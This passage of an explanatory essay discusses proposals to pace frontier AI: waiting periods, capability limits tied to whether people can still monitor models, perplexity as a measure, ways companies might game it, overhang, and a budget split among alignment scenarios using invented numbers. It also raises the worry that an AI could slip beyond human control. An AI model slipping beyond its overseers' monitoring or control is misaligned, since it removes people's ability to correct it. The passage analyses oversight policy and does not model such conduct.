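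Amodei wants a slower pace, which presupposes that research can catch up if it has more time. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. In the earlier example where a year's delay added about 4 percentage points to the chance of success, 90 days would add 1 point and 14 days about 0.15. The wait applies to each new model, so the delays could add up, but they are small compared with the decades that some sceptics think are necessary.

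MIRI's call to stop until someone has solved alignment presupposes the deadline claim too, but with a much longer delay.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, instead propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman don't say where it should be, who would enforce it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

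A limit that can be loosened makes most sense if alignment research can catch up. But the proposal also rests on a worry outside the three claims. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the warning that even if AI is perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control." This worry is a reason for limits even if researchers solve alignment.

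Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Lower scores are better, and a perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain about each next word as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with the company's figures and an offer to collaborate. He agrees that developers must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight while alignment remains uncertain, which again fits the deadline claim. But he argues that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that perplexity doesn't capture.

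*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example of gaming such a limit. A model that never writes the letter Z gives zero probability to any text containing one, so its perplexity is infinite, however capable it is. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one.

Larsen and colleagues also warn of an "overhang", a stock of unused improvements that companies build up while a limit is in force. Suppose AI would otherwise reach a dangerous level in two years. Under the limit, companies hold their models at the present level for two years while they keep inventing better methods, then use them all at once and reach the dangerous level in six months. Researchers gain six months overall, but they have only six months, instead of two years, to study systems between the present level and the dangerous one.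 Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because an overhang does net harm only if the later surge does more harm than the extra time does good. They would prefer to limit the stock of unused methods as well.

Limiting the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable would slow progress and could also speed up safety research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set out rules for deciding what counts as capabilities work, so that companies can use the rest of their computing power to improve safety. For example, if a company uses 90 per cent of it for capabilities and 10 per cent for safety, halving the capabilities share could raise the safety share to 55 per cent. Companies would have an incentive to relabel capabilities work as something else, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count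 some harmless activities as capabilities work than let dangerous ones through.

### Dividing a budget among the claims

Someone who can't tell which claim is true can compare kinds of work by their average value. In this example, where all the numbers are invented, a funder who controls all spending on the problem gives a 20 per cent credence to impossibility, 20 per cent to infeasibility, 40 per cent to the deadline claim and 20 per cent to alignment being solved in time whatever the funder does. The table shows how many percentage points each doubling of spending adds to humanity's chance of survival.

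| Work | If impossible | If infeasible | If too late | Average | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research on a full solution | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2.4 | 30 per cent |
| Narrower systems that are easy to check | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1.6 | 20 per cent |
| Enforceable limits on capability | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2.4 | 30 per cent |
| Tests of whether systems are aligned | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 20 per cent |

If each doubling of funding adds a fixed amount of value, the best split is in proportion to the averages. The last column shows this split. Research on a full solution gets 30 per cent even though it is worthless under two of the claims. That share would rise to 46 per cent if the funder became certain of the deadline claim, and fall to zero if the funder became certain of either of the others.

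Limits and tests have some value under each claim, and they work better together. A limit that loosens only when safeguards pass a test would act as a permanent ban if alignment were impossible. If alignment were feasible only up to some level, the limit would hold AI at that level, and if research were merely late, the limit would give researchers time. This works only if the test is reliable, and Anthropic warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. Under all three claims, it is therefore worth funding better tests and building up the flexible resources that Ord recommends, such as money and political influence.

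### The case against hedging

A single donor usually shouldn't copy the last column. If the world already spends 80 per cent of the budget on research and 5 per cent on limits, an extra dollar for limits does 16 times as much good as one for research, so the donor should give everything to limits. Ord similarly concludes in *Broad Timelines* that uncertainty about when AI will transform the world matters even more for what people do together than for what each does alone.

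Splitting a budget can also waste money. If a campaign for an international treaty achieves nothing with less than half the budget, giving it 30 per cent takes that money from other work for no benefit. The funder should give the campaign at least half the budget or nothing.

Delaying AI also has downsides. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Bostrom calculates how much such delays matter to people alive today, but stresses that his calculation leaves out other important considerations. Someone who thinks alignment is likely to succeed soon may therefore lose more from a long delay than they gain in safety.

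A ban on building superintelligence could increase the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that careful companies building one now would have a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A ban prevents this while it holds, but if it fails, a reckless developer builds the system with a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe. The ban then reduces the overall risk only if it has more than a two-in-three chance of holding. If alignment research is so far behind that the careful companies' risk is 50 per cent, the ban needs only a better than one-in-six chance of holding. If alignment is impossible and anyone who builds the system will cause a catastrophe, a ban with any chance of holding reduces the risk.
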